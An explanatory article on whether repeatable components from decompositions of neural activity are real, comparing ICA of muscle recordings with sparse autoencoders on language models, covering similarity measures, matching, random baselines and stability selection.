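# Whether repeatable components in decompositions of neural activity are real

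## What a decomposition is, and what it would mean for a component to be real

A decomposition algorithm rewrites a recording of many simultaneous signals as a sum of simpler parts. Neuroscientists apply such algorithms to voltages from the scalp, nerves and muscles, where each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many cells. Since about 2023, researchers who study the inner workings of trained neural networks have applied closely related algorithms to the internal activity of language models. In both fields, the output is a list of components, each with a fixed pattern (how strongly it shows up on each electrode or artificial neuron) and an activity (when, or on which inputs, it is present).

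Many of these algorithms start from a random point, so a second run can return some of the same components but not others. Whether researchers can treat the recurring components as discoveries about the muscle or the network, and dismiss the rest, depends on what "real" means and on what they changed between runs.

### One recording, several decompositions

Arrange the measurements in a table X, with one row for each moment (or each input) and one column for each channel. A decomposition is then a pair of smaller tables whose product comes close to X:

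X ≈ SA

S holds the activities, one column per component, and A holds the patterns, one row per component. Many texts write the transpose of this model, X = AS, where each column of X is a time point.

The experimenter measures only X. Both S and A are unknown, and X alone does not fix them. Suppose two electrodes record (2, 1) at the first moment, (1, 2) at the second and (3, 3) at the third. Here are two decompositions:

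| Decomposition | Patterns | Activities at moment 1 | Activities at moment 2 | Activities at moment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Sum and difference | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 3 and 0 |

In the "two neighbours" decomposition, each source sits nearer to one electrode, and the two fire separately and then together. In the "sum and difference" decomposition, one process is always on and reaches both electrodes equally, while another pushes their voltages in opposite directions. Both reproduce the recording exactly, so a more precise voltmeter would not help us choose between them. There are infinitely many other exact decompositions, because SA equals (SM)(M⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix M. Every algorithm therefore has to add an assumption about what sources are like, and the components it returns depend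 on that assumption.

### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the sources are statistically independent. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights.

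Two sources are independent if the value of one gives no information about the value of the other. This is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of variables that is equally likely to be (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) or (−1, 0). Their correlation is zero, but if one variable is 1, the other must be 0.

Most ICA algorithms work in two steps. The first, whitening, transforms the channels so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This leaves essentially a rotation to find, which correlations cannot determine because whitened data stay uncorrelated under any rotation. The second step therefore uses the shape of the distributions. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so the algorithm searches for the rotation whose outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible.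 One measure of that distance is kurtosis, which is E{y⁴} − 3 for a signal y with mean zero and variance one. It is zero for a Gaussian signal and positive for a spiky one that stays near zero most of the time.

The method does not determine the sign, scale or order of the components, but this rarely matters. A more serious limitation is that it cannot separate Gaussian sources from one another, because their joint distribution after whitening is the same in every direction.

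### Sparse dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Basic ICA returns as many components as there are channels. Sparse dictionary learning allows many more patterns than channels (the list of patterns is the dictionary) by assuming that only a few are active at any one time.

In the example above, "two neighbours" is the sparser decomposition, with four non-zero activities against five. A dictionary with the three patterns (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) is sparser still, because each pattern is active only once, but this "decomposition" is just a copy of the data. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the same limiting case for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, where an infinitely large dictionary with one active entry per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and contain no structure. Sparsity is therefore a useful preference, but it isn't enough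 to show that one decomposition is truer than another.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the form of dictionary learning now commonly used on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it directly to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. At each stage of processing, a language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Researchers use SAEs because they hypothesize that the model encodes more features in these vectors than the vectors have dimensions.

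An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of activities, most of them zero:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the learned directions and correspond to the rows of A, while f(x) corresponds to one row of S. Each direction together with its activity is a feature, the SAE's version of a component. Training starts from random weights, set by the seed, and adjusts them to reduce a loss. The main term is the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the reconstructed one. Most variants add a penalty for using too many features.

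The variants differ mainly in σ, the rule that sets activities to zero. Suppose the encoder's raw values for four features are 3.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5.

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty.** ReLU removes only the negative value and leaves 3.0, 0.9 and 0.2. The L1 penalty adds the sum of the activities to the loss, which drives weak ones towards zero during training but also shrinks the strong ones. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note a loophole: scaling the activities down and the directions up lowers the penalty and changes nothing else. Training therefore usually holds every direction at length one.
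- **TopK.** This rule keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, it leaves 3.0 and 0.9. Gao and colleagues adopted it because it fixes the number of active features directly and needs no penalty. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.
- **JumpReLU.** Each feature has its own learned threshold. With all thresholds at 1, only 3.0 survives, at full strength. The penalty (L0) counts the active features. A count moves in jumps and gives training no slope to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how the average loss changes as the threshold moves.

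Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU dictionaries reconstructed the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at least as well as TopK dictionaries at equal sparsity. Randomly chosen features from the two were about equally easy to interpret. Researchers cannot use either measure to identify one dictionary as correct, which is part of why they have turned to repeatability.

### Motor units and the electromyogram

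A motor neuron has its cell body in the spinal cord or brainstem and sends a long axon to a muscle, where it branches. Each neuron usually drives tens to several hundred muscle fibres (Klotz and Rohlén, 2025, *Revisiting convolutive blind source separation for identifying spiking motor neuron activity*). The neuron and its muscle fibres form a motor unit. When the neuron fires, its muscle fibres fire too, and together they produce a brief voltage wave called the motor unit action potential.

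An electromyogram (EMG) is a recording of these voltages, from electrodes on the skin or inside the muscle. Because the muscle fibres repeat the neuron's discharges one for one, and much more loudly, an EMG carries the firing times of individual cells in the spinal cord. It carries them all mixed together, though. Klotz and Rohlén write the signal at electrode i as

x_i(t) = Σ_j Σ_l h_ij(l) s_j(t − l) + ε_i(t)

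Here s_j is the spike train of motor unit j, h_ij is the shape of its action potential at that electrode, l is the delay since the spike, and ε_i is noise. A source therefore contributes a waveform spread over time rather than a single value. Adding delayed copies of every channel lets the model be written again in the form X ≈ SA. Most current extraction algorithms for such recordings are variants of ICA.

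The assumptions hold only approximately, because motor neurons share some of their input and their spike trains are therefore not fully independent. Separation can still work because each spike train is sparse and a sum of several looks more Gaussian than one alone. But Klotz and Rohlén stress that even knowing every waveform would not typically be enough to reconstruct the whole population of motor neurons in a muscle. Small or deep units tend to be lost in the noise, so a unit can easily exist without a corresponding component.

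### Three things that "real" can mean

A researcher who calls a component real may be making any of three claims.

**The component is not an accident of this sample.** In the review *Independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen (2013) asks whether an algorithm could have produced the component from pure noise. *How Many Separable Sources?* explains that when the data contain several Gaussian signals, which the ICA model does not allow for, the algorithm still splits them into "sources", and random fluctuations determine the split. Each of these sources has a pattern and an activity like any other component, but a fresh sample would give different ones.

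**The component corresponds to a distinct source.** For an EMG, this means that the spike train belongs to one motor unit, not a blend of two or a fragment of one. For a language model, it means that the direction matches one separate item in the network's own representation, if the representation has such items.

**The system uses the component.** In a language model, the direction would have to affect later stages of processing and, through them, the output. An activation vector could in principle contain information that no later stage uses. There is little doubt that the nervous system uses motor units, since it moves the muscle through them.

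Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They separate recovering a specified structure from identifying computations the model uses, and both from giving a feature a meaningful description or finding it useful for some task. They argue that success at one does not imply success at another.

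Repetition is direct evidence that a component is not an accident, but it is evidence that the component is a distinct source only if the algorithm's assumptions suit the system and leave just one possible decomposition. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds uncorrelated components in order of variance, shows why this condition is needed. Suppose the true patterns are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the two sources vary independently and equally strongly. PCA then returns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are the sum and difference of the true patterns, up to scale. Given enough data, it will return these same two components from every half of the recording, even though neither is a source.

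Rerunning the decomposition cannot show whether the system uses a component, because the algorithm only analyzes the recording and changes nothing in the system.

Careful statements in the literature fit this division. Hyvärinen writes that components similar enough across separate data sets can be assumed to correspond to something real, but he is contrasting real components with random results. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should give priority to consistent SAE features, because a feature that keeps emerging is more likely to be a stable pattern learned from the data than an artefact of one run. This is a reasonable argument that the feature is not an accident, but it does not show that the feature is a unit of the model's computation.

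### Four kinds of repetition

"We ran it again" can describe four quite different tests.

| What changes | What stays the same | Accident that the test addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | Data, settings, system | The random starting point, and any poor solution in which the search got stuck |
| The part of the data | Recording or data set, system | The particular moments or texts that fell into the sample |
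| The recording or data set | System | Electrode placement, that day's noise, the choice of text collection |
| The system itself | Algorithm, kind of system | Peculiarities of one person or one trained network |

Hyvärinen distinguishes computational reliability, which concerns the algorithm's starting point, from statistical reliability, which concerns the sample. Song and colleagues measure how often SAE features recur when the seed changes but the training data do not, as do Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. High agreement in such a test shows that the search is dependable, but all the runs may have picked up the same quirk of the same text. A fully deterministic algorithm would score 100 per cent whatever data it received.

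Changing the system is a different kind of test, because a component that doesn't reappear in another system may still be real. No motor neuron in one person is the same cell as a motor neuron in another, but nobody doubts that both cells exist. Two separately trained language models might likewise contain different features that are each real in their own model. Repetition across systems is better evidence of how general a component is than of whether it exists.

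All four tests keep the algorithm the same, so a component that owes its form to the algorithm's assumptions can pass them, as the PCA example does when the test uses new parts of the data. A component can also fail to return for at least two reasons. For each missing SAE feature, Gerasimov and colleagues ask whether the direction is absent from the new run or whether the new run has described the same region of activation space with a different set of directions.

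### An anatomical object and a learned direction

Decompositions of muscle activity and of language models differ most in what "source" refers to. Charles Sherrington proposed the concept of the motor unit in the 1920s, long before anyone decomposed a multichannel EMG by computer. A motor unit is defined as a motor neuron and the muscle fibres it controls, without reference to any algorithm. A decomposition can therefore be wrong about a motor unit, and measurements from a second instrument may reveal the error.

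An SAE feature has no comparable definition so far. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit. It attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis, and says the dictionary element is now the dominant usage. In that usage, a feature is whatever the SAE has learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the internal item that carries information, from the content, which is what the information is about. A sensible label for the content, such as "French text", does not establish that the direction is a separate vehicle.

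Some researchers hope that SAEs will converge on a canonical set of features that is unique and complete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs trained with different random seeds and concluded that an SAE gives a pragmatically useful decomposition, not a full list of the features the model uses. Synthetic data has a ground truth because the experimenter chose the dictionary, but nobody has an independent list of a trained language model's features to check either view against.

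The difference matters most when two sources always act together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two true features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. Two motor neurons that always fired together would also merge into one component in an EMG, and that component would recur across runs. An anatomist could still count two cells, but there is no agreed way yet to count the two features without going back to the activations.

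## Deciding that two runs found the same component

A decomposition algorithm returns its components in no fixed order. Feature 4,211 of one sparse autoencoder has no particular relation to feature 4,211 of another trained from a different seed, and the third component of one ICA run may be the ninth in the next, with its sign reversed. To decide that two runs found the same component, researchers have to choose a similarity measure, a rule for pairing components and a threshold. They also need to know how much agreement unrelated components would show. The same two runs can look consistent or inconsistent depending on these choices.

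### Measures of similarity

For two patterns a and b, the usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two patterns is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It doesn't depend on the patterns' lengths, which suits decompositions that leave the scale undetermined. ICA also leaves the sign undetermined, so ICA researchers take the absolute value. In an SAE whose activities are never negative, two opposite directions are different features, although some SAE studies take the absolute value anyway.

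Components that are plainly different can have a high cosine. The two true patterns in the earlier two-electrode example, (2, 1) and (1, 2), have a cosine of 0.8. Adding channels does not always prevent this. In *High-density magnetomyography is superior to high-density surface electromyography for motor unit decomposition*, Klotz, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) simulated muscles under a grid of 70 electrodes. They shifted the waveforms of each pair of motor units in time until they lined up, then computed one cosine over all electrodes and time samples. Two motor units lying close together reached 0.99. With 5 mm of fat under the skin, the average over all pairs was 0.76, because the tissue blurs the voltages before they reach the electrodes. With a threshold of 0.7, two different motor units with that average cosine would be counted as the same one.

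Comparing activities can avoid this problem. If A and B are the sets of places or moments at which two components are present, their Jaccard overlap is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For maps, A and B are sets of pixels or electrodes, and an ultrasound study of muscle compares its maps this way. For SAE features, they can be the sets of inputs on which each feature is active. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this overlap as well as the cosine, because its directions have only a few non-zero entries, which limits how high the cosine can be. A direction with 16 non-zero entries cannot have a cosine above √(16/256) = 0.25 with one spread evenly over 256 entries, even if the two features are active on the same texts.

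For spike trains, the corresponding measure is the rate of agreement:

RoA = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Klotz and colleagues use the rate of agreement, TP / (TP + FP + FN), to compare an estimated spike train with the true one. TP is the number of spikes that appear in both trains to within 0.5 milliseconds, FP the number that appear only in the estimate, and FN the number that appear only in the true train. This is the Jaccard formula applied to firing times. Swapping the two trains doesn't change the result, so the measure also works for two runs when nobody knows which is right. If one run finds 100 spikes and another finds 95, and 90 coincide, the rate of agreement is 90 / (90 + 5 + 10), or 0.86. Two neighbouring motor units with almost identical waveforms still fire at different moments, so their true spike trains have a low rate of agreement.

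Researchers can compare SAE features by their encoder weights, their decoder weights or both. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both. It studies transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. The paper says that a feature should recur between seeds to be considered "real", but comparing seeds can't show that a feature is real.

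### Pairing the components

The simplest rule takes each component in run A and looks for its most similar counterpart in run B. This is nearest-neighbour matching. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose study of unstable features came up earlier, build their measure of repeatability on it. They train one "anchor" SAE and N others, and for each anchor feature i they compute

p̂_i = (number of the other runs with a feature at cosine 0.7 or more) / N

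Gerasimov and colleagues thus give every feature its own score. Nothing in the rule stops two anchor features from claiming the same counterpart.

One-to-one matching uses each component once and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Two runs with three components each can be paired in only six ways, but with 16,384 components each, the number of possible pairings has about 62,000 digits. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all. The number of steps it takes grows with the cube of the number of components.

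Suppose two runs return three components each, with these cosines:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| a₃ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Nearest-neighbour matching from run A pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁, and a₃ with b₃. All three matches pass a similarity threshold of 0.7, so run B seems to have reproduced every component from run A. When the matching starts from run B, only two of the three components pass, because the best match for b₂ is a₁, with a similarity of only 0.60.

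Hungarian matching can pair b₁ with only one of a₁ and a₂, and it selects the assignment with the highest total. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives 0.95 + 0.25 + 0.80 = 2.00. Pairing a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁ gives 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.30, so the algorithm selects this assignment. Two of the three pairs pass, but the pair containing a₁ fails, even though b₁ is a nearly perfect copy of a₁.

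Both rules can mislead when a run contains near-duplicates. Nearest-neighbour matching can count two near-duplicates in one run as two successes when the other run contains the pattern only once. Hungarian matching penalizes duplicates, but the one it leaves unmatched may be the one closer to the other run's component. Counting the duplicates within each run first is therefore worthwhile. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this by grouping directions so that every pair within a group exceeds a similarity threshold, and repeats the count at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9.

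Each rule has a matching average. The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) averages over nearest neighbours:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/F) Σ_i max_j cos(a_i, b_j)

where F is the number of components in A. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses MMCS to compare the features learned by an SAE with the known weight vectors of a specially built network, and the same formula serves for two runs. In the example, MMCS is 0.88 from A to B and 0.78 from B to A, so a study should give the direction or average the two.

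The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) averages the absolute cosines over the Hungarian pairs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) adapted it from a measure used in ICA, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. PW-MCC is 0.77 in the example. It cannot exceed MMCS computed with absolute cosines, because a component's assigned partner cannot match it more closely than its nearest neighbour does. For dictionaries of 65,536 features, one comparison took Song and colleagues a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. If the true dictionary is known, they use the same formula to compare a learned dictionary with it.

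### Clustering components from many runs

Pairwise matching becomes awkward with many runs because two components that match a third may not match each other. With a cosine threshold of 0.7, matching components can be up to about 46 degrees apart, so component a can match b, and b can match c, while a and c are perpendicular.

*ICASSO* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) pools the components from many runs of ICA and groups similar ones. The runs can differ in their starting point, their bootstrap sample (moments drawn at random from the recording, with repeats allowed), or both. Extracting 20 components in each of 100 runs, for example, gives 2,000 estimates to group.

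Stabilized-ica's *Icasso algorithm* measures similarity by the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine of the angle between two signals after subtracting their means. Every estimate begins as its own cluster. The program repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest average similarity between their members, until the number of clusters equals the number of components in each run. With 100 runs, a component that returned every time should form a tight cluster of 100 estimates, one from each run. If a cluster has 150 members, some runs must have contributed more than one, and the cluster may combine two components.

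According to its documentation, Icasso users should inspect the clusters in a tree diagram and a two-dimensional plot, and read a compact cluster as a sign that a similar estimate recurs. A common score for compactness is the average similarity inside the cluster minus the average similarity to everything outside it. This score separates dependable estimates from erratic ones within a single analysis. But it does not show how compact a cluster would be by chance, and the procedure returns clusters for any input, including noise.

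### How similar are unrelated components?

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and typically differs from it by about 1/√d. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, give the average absolute value as √(2/(πd)), which is 0.035 for d = 512. This is the right baseline for one pair chosen in advance. A matching rule picks the best of F candidates, so its baseline is a good deal higher when F is large.

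A short calculation gives an upper limit. For a random direction and any positive number t, the average of exp(t·cos) is at most exp(t²/2d). The exponential of the largest of F cosines cannot exceed the sum of all F exponentials, so its average is at most F·exp(t²/2d). Since the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, taking logarithms gives

E[max cos] ≤ (ln F)/t + t/(2d)

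The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2d ln F), where it becomes

E[max cos] ≤ √(2 ln F / d)

Here are the results for a typical language-model SAE and for a small decomposition of a 32-channel recording:

| | F = 16,384 and d = 768 | F = 100 and d = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the average best cosine | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| A threshold of 0.7 as a multiple of that limit | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Probability that the best random candidate reaches 0.7 | below 10⁻⁷⁰ | about 3 in 10,000 |

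The limits are slightly high, and the actual averages are nearer 0.14 and 0.43. Using absolute cosines changes F to 2F in the formula, which makes little difference.

In the first case, a cosine of 0.7 rules out random coincidence, but it is still an open question whether two directions 46 degrees apart should count as the same component. In the second case, chance normally produces mediocre matches, and 0.7 is only somewhat better. Random directions still rarely reach 0.7 if they spread evenly over all 32 dimensions. But if neighbouring electrodes record nearly the same thing and the patterns really vary in only ten dimensions, the best of 100 random candidates will exceed 0.7 more than half the time. The simulated EMG is more extreme. Each waveform consists of 70 channels and many time samples, yet different motor units had an average cosine of 0.76, so a chance level based on the nominal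 number of dimensions would be far too low.

Activity measures have their own chance levels. If two features are each active on a share p of inputs, independently of each other, their expected Jaccard overlap is about p/(2 − p). This is 0.005 for features active on 1 per cent of inputs and 0.33 for features active on half of them. Common features therefore pass a single Jaccard threshold more easily.

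Unrelated spike trains agree very little by chance. Two unrelated motor units firing ten times a second for 30 seconds produce about 300 spikes each. With a tolerance of 0.5 milliseconds either way, about three spikes will coincide by accident, a rate of agreement of 0.005. Decomposition can return the same train with a small delay, so researchers usually try several shifts and keep the best, but even 100 shifts would leave the accidental agreement below about 0.02. Motor neurons share some input, so they do not fire quite independently, and this raises the figure somewhat. It is still far below 0.86, so the choice of threshold matters much less for spike trains than for directions.

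For brain imaging, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, replaced the fixed threshold with a significance test. They criticized existing methods for often relying on arbitrary thresholds to judge components. Their null model assumes that either ICA failed completely or it worked but the subjects have entirely different components. The test estimates the parameters of the null distribution from the observed data instead of assuming them, as described in *Specific Resting-State Brain Networks in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, a study that applied the test. Each similarity then gets a p-value, which a clustering step uses to limit the rate of false clusters and, separately, the proportion of false members added to clusters. Estimating the null from the data makes the test better suited to recordings whose channels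 overlap, where evenly spread random directions are a poor model.

### Sparse autoencoders against a random baseline

Two studies from 2026 compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries from different seeds with random dictionaries. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) expected by chance from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines. The predictions were within 0.03 per cent of measured baselines for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

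Liu's first test network was a small transformer with 128-dimensional activations, built for arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss of its SAEs stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). At that point, dictionaries from different seeds were no more alike than random ones. But the MMCS of the TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random level, so the random level must have been about 0.30. Anyone who stopped training when the loss flattened would have concluded too early that the features do not repeat.

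The same separation appeared in three small open language models, Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. At layer 21 of the largest, Liu varied the size of the dictionary from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of dimensions they fill. With enough training, agreement between seeds reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level at every size. Seeds had seemed to stop agreeing above a certain dictionary size, but longer training removed that threshold. The multiple is higher than in the arithmetic network, but the agreement isn't closer, because the random level is so low in 1,024 dimensions. For a dictionary of ten thousand directions, 4.7 times that level is a cosine of only about 0.6.

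A score above the random level is also not enough to show that two runs found the same component. When Liu restarted dead features (features that had stopped being active), the MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the ordinary baseline, so measuring only at epoch 10 would have suggested excellent consistency. Liu attributes the jump to training dynamics, not to learned structure. Restarting may have sent the dead features of both runs towards the same poorly reconstructed inputs.

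The other study, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (also titled *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*), examined SAEs trained with limited computing power on a stored set of activations. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions between runs was still within 1.5 per cent of the random level. Longer training made the directions more similar, but agreement in when the features were active and in functional tests lagged behind. Comparing directions alone can therefore overstate how well two runs agree.

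This study also treats the comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Three runs give three pairs, but each run belongs to two of them, so one unusual run lowers two of the three values. Reporting the spread of the three values as if they were independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

Song and colleagues' results support the point about training time. They tracked seven kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, and PW-MCC rose throughout training for all of them. For one kind, BatchTopK, it was still rising after 250,000 steps. The highest value they found was about 0.80, in the setting shown in the first column of the table above, where chance gives at most 0.16. Low agreement between SAEs is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also shows that agreement had stopped rising.

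### Averages and shares

Studies summarize the matches either as an average similarity, such as MMCS or PW-MCC, or as the share of components whose best match is above a threshold. Suppose half of the components in one pair of runs have a best match of 1.0 and the other half 0.3, while every component in a second pair has a best match of 0.65. Both averages are 0.65. At a threshold of 0.7, the share is 50 per cent in the first pair and zero in the second.

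Something like the first pair does occur. The forum post *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* compares a dictionary with a larger one and reports best-match cosines with one peak near 0.3 and another near 1. It speculates that the upper group contains the real features and the lower group contains dead features or noise. Hardly any features have a cosine near an average that falls between the two peaks.

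Jedryszek and Crook give a case in which the two summaries rank the same settings in opposite orders. They trained SAEs with 1,568 features on images of handwritten digits, using three seeds for each setting:

| Setting | Mean best cosine | Share with a best cosine above 0.7 | Share under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate starting weights for encoder and decoder, with a penalty on large weights | 0.51 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
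| Decoder starts as a copy of the encoder and its directions keep length one, no penalty | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |

The first setting has a slightly higher average similarity, but the share of features above 0.7 is more than six times as large in the second. The first setting is ahead again under the strict rule, which requires the Hungarian matchings of the encoder and the decoder to agree and both cosines to exceed 0.7. Most of the features counted as shared in the second setting therefore have a similar decoder direction somewhere in the other run but don't meet the strict rule.

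A single average can also be hard to interpret without a chance level. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, reports the mean, the median and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It describes a mean of about 0.35 as low consistency. That mean would be more than twice the chance level for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, but below the chance level for 100 directions in 32 dimensions.

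Two of the best-known figures about SAEs use different measures, so the gap between them does not show how much better one SAE is. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30 per cent of features were shared between seeds in an SAE on Llama 3 8B, while Song and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features for Pythia-160M. The change of measure does not explain the whole gap, however. In one comparison of two TopK SAEs by Song and colleagues, about 83 per cent of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and 8 per cent were below 0.34. The average cosine rose with how often the features were active, from 0.51 for the 127 rarest, which were active between 0.1 and 2.4 times per million tokens (fragments of text), to 0.96 for the most active group.

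## Stability selection and split samples

After researchers settle what counts as a match, they still have to decide how often a component must recur before they keep it. Stability selection, a statistical method, addresses a related problem: finding the few variables among many that help predict an outcome. It reruns the analysis on random halves of the data and counts how often each variable is selected. It also gives an upper limit on the expected number of false selections, but this limit depends on conditions that decompositions of neural activity do not fully meet.

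### Selecting variables on random halves

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010), in *Stability selection*, illustrate the method with data on a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. The data include the rate of vitamin production and the activity of 4,088 genes for each of 115 samples. They used the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, to select genes. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the selected genes are those with non-zero coefficients.

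With so many genes and so few samples, some genes will correlate with the outcome by chance. To see how much this matters, Meinshausen and Bühlmann left six genes intact and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, which broke any link between those genes and the outcome. They set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, the usual method, which picks the strength that best predicts held-out samples. The resulting model contained 14 shuffled genes.

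Stability selection can be wrapped around the lasso or any other selector:

1. Draw half of the samples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half and note which variables it picks.
3. Repeat this many times. Meinshausen and Bühlmann find 100 repeats sufficient.
4. For each variable, compute the share of halves from which the selector picked it.
5. Keep the variables whose share is at least a threshold π.

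If the analyst tries several penalties, each variable's score is its highest selection share across them. In the vitamin data, three of the six unshuffled genes stood out from the shuffled ones by their lasso coefficients, and at least four did by their selection shares.

### The limit on false selections

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

V is the number of noise variables (those with no effect on the outcome) that the procedure keeps, and E(V) is its average over repeated data sets. When run on half of the data, the selector picks q of the p candidate variables on average. The threshold π must be above 0.5.

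With p = 1000 and q = 20, q²/p is 0.4, so the limit is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 false selections at π = 0.9 and 0.4/0.2 = 2 at π = 0.6. A single run of the selector could return 20 noise variables. Because the limit grows with q², a selector that picks 50 variables instead of 20 raises the limit at π = 0.9 to about 3.1.

The proof starts with one noise variable. Suppose the selector picks it from a random half of the samples with probability at most q/p, which is 0.02 in the example. If the samples are split into two disjoint halves, the halves are independent, so the selector picks the variable from both with probability at most 0.02², or 0.0004.

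The next step connects this probability to the selection share. For one split, let a be 1 if the selector picks the variable from one half and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for the other half. The product (1 − a)(1 − b) cannot be negative, so ab is at least a + b − 1. Averaging over all splits shows that if a variable has selection share π, the selector picks it from both halves in a share of at least 2π − 1 of the splits. For a variable with a share of 0.9, this is at least 80 per cent of the splits.

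By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of 0.0004 reaches 0.8 with probability at most 0.0004/0.8, or 0.0005. There are at most 1000 noise variables, so the expected number that pass is at most 0.5.

The proof needs two assumptions to show that each noise variable's selection probability is at most q/p. The first is that the selector is no worse than guessing, which keeps the average of these probabilities at or below q/p. The second is that the noise variables are exchangeable. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (Hofner, Boccuto and Göker, 2014) explains that this essentially means the selector is equally likely to pick any of them. Without exchangeability, the selector could pick one noise variable in nearly every half-sample while the average stays low.

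Meinshausen and Bühlmann construct an example in which only two of 200 variables affect the outcome, but a third is correlated with both. Once that correlation exceeds 0.5, the lasso always selects the third variable too. Resampling does little to remove it, because the correlation is present in every half of the data. The randomized lasso multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor in every run. It still picks the two real variables with a probability close to 1, but picks the third far less often. Perturbing the algorithm can therefore expose a false variable that survives resampling.

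The exchangeability assumption may matter less in practice than this example suggests. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took real measurements of genes and DNA sequences and simulated the outcomes, so they knew which variables mattered. Exchangeability most probably failed in these data, but the number of false selections stayed close to the intended level. They also tested the method on data with no structure, which they made by shuffling each of 160 genes independently. None of the 12,720 possible pairs was truly linked, and the method selected very few or none.

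### Tighter limits and what they assume

Shah and Samworth (2013), in *Variable selection with error control*, run the selector on both halves of each split, a scheme called complementary pairs. The limit in the original theorem applies to an average over every possible half, which nobody computes in practice. With complementary pairs, the limit holds for any number of splits, even one.

The bound also holds without either assumption, but it then applies to variables that the selector has a low probability of picking from a half, rather than to noise variables. Low means at most some value θ, usually q/p. The expected number of these variables that pass is at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number of them that the selector picks from a single half.

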